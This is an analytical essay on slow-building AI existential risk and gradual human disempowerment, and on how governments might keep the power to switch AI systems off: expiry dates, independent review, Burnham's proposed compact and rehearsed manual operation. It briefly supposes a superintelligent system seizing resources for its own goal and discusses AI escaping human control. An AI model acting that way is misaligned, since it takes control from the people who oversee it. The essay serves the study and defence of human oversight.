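A government may never face a single moment when it must choose between keeping an AI system and shutting it down. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The usual account is a sudden disaster, such as a superintelligent system seizing resources for a goal of its own. In the alternative, which Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, many smaller harms weaken economies and political institutions over years, until a shock they could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

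Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. AI-made propaganda has destroyed trust in the news, surveillance has discouraged dissent, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments can't agree on a response because nobody believes what they hear. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems would have ended civilisation alone. In this compound crisis, AI both weakens society's defences and triggers the collapse.

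Many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh points out that the world is now much more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This is a good reason to doubt that a collapse would stay local, but a weaker reason to doubt that people would recover, since the world did recover from COVID-19. Grey and Segerie note an argument that a collapse from which humanity never recovers is possible but extremely unlikely. The scenario is therefore more convincing as a route to a global catastrophe than to a permanent one.

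A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic, and proposes a network of oversight bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. But Kasirzadeh does not specify what level of harm should raise the alarm. Until someone sets that threshold, a regulator could not use the theory to decide whether adding another automated food programme would create too much risk.

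*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why people might lose influence even without a disaster. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. If AI took over most of this work, institutions could neglect people with few consequences for themselves. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder to resist losing it in another. For example, a state that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have more reason to listen to those companies than to voters, so elections might continue but their results would matter less.

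Oil-rich states are a partial test of this idea, because their governments can fund themselves with oil money and rely less on taxes. Many are autocracies. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, so a government's need for its citizens' money isn't the only thing that keeps it accountable.

Critics can also point out that pensioners do little paid work but have a lot of political influence. If AI systems did what their users wanted, people could use them to watch the government and organise against it. Kulveit and his co-authors expect competition to make human control harder to keep, since a company or country that insisted on human supervision could fall behind rivals that did not. That pressure is real, but it is hard to say whether it would outweigh every law and election that pushed the other way. The change they describe is plausible, but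 nobody has a good estimate of how far or how fast it would go.

An emergency would speed up either process, because officials would have a reason to automate in weeks what they would otherwise debate for years. They would also have a chance to set limits before anyone depends on the system.

### Which remedies have governments tried?

Denmark put an expiry date on its emergency powers in March 2020, when parliament passed a very broad epidemic law within a day on condition that it lapse after a year. An account on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, criticises the law for giving the government so much power for that long. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, records that an earlier set of changes had a limit of only three months. The deadline forced a new decision, and the law that replaced the emergency powers in March 2021 gave parliament more say over restrictions. But the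 deadline did not prevent abuse in the meantime. In November 2020 the government ordered farmers to kill all of the country's mink, with no legal basis for the order.

Deadlines can also fail because a government declares a new emergency. Hungary ended its pandemic emergency in 2022 only after declaring another over the war in Ukraine, and it repeatedly extended the second one. A legal deadline for shutting off an AI system is also of little use if nobody can do the system's work afterwards. A better rule would require the government to show, before each renewal, that it could still manage without the software.

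Independent review has worked in some places. Norway launched a contact-tracing app in April 2020. In June its data protection authority warned that it would ban the app for intruding too far on privacy, and the public health institute stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. Infections were low at the time, so giving up the app did little harm. Courts have a more uneven record. In *Constitutional Courts in States of Emergency*, Gárdos-Orosz compares Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. All four constitutions kept the courts' power of review in force during emergencies, but the courts' performance and impact varied considerably.

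Reviewers of an AI system would also need technical access. A judge can read a decree, but to learn why an AI system had cut off a district's rations, the judge might need the model, its data and a record of every change to it.

Someone must also have the authority to stop the system. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four safeguards he wants in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

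The compact is still a proposal, and the first safeguard may be hard to deliver. Britain's AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham's principle would also leave a gap even if every government accepted it. In Forethought's coup scenarios, a human is in control throughout, and the danger is that nobody can overrule that person. Burnham says elected governments should shape AI's future, but he doesn't specify in his four safeguards who could stop a government that refused to give up its own emergency system. A country could close part of this gap by giving a court or a parliamentary committee the power to suspend the system and staff able to carry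 out the order.

Manual operation can work, as it did in Ukraine in December 2015 after hackers took over the controls of three electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and most people had power again within six hours. The companies still had manual switches and crews who knew how to use them. A more automated grid might have taken much longer to restore, and a national food programme would be larger and slower to take over than a few dozen substations.

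Relief agencies could test whether they can take back control by rehearsing it. Once a year, one region might distribute its food for a week with the AI system switched off but ready to take over if people risked going hungry. The exercise would keep staff in practice and give leaders a measured estimate of *H*, the harm from switching off, which they would otherwise have to guess during a crisis. If a region's deliveries fell by 5 per cent in the first year's exercise and by 30 per cent in the fourth, the government would know that it was losing the ability to manage without the system, and would still have time to hire and train people.
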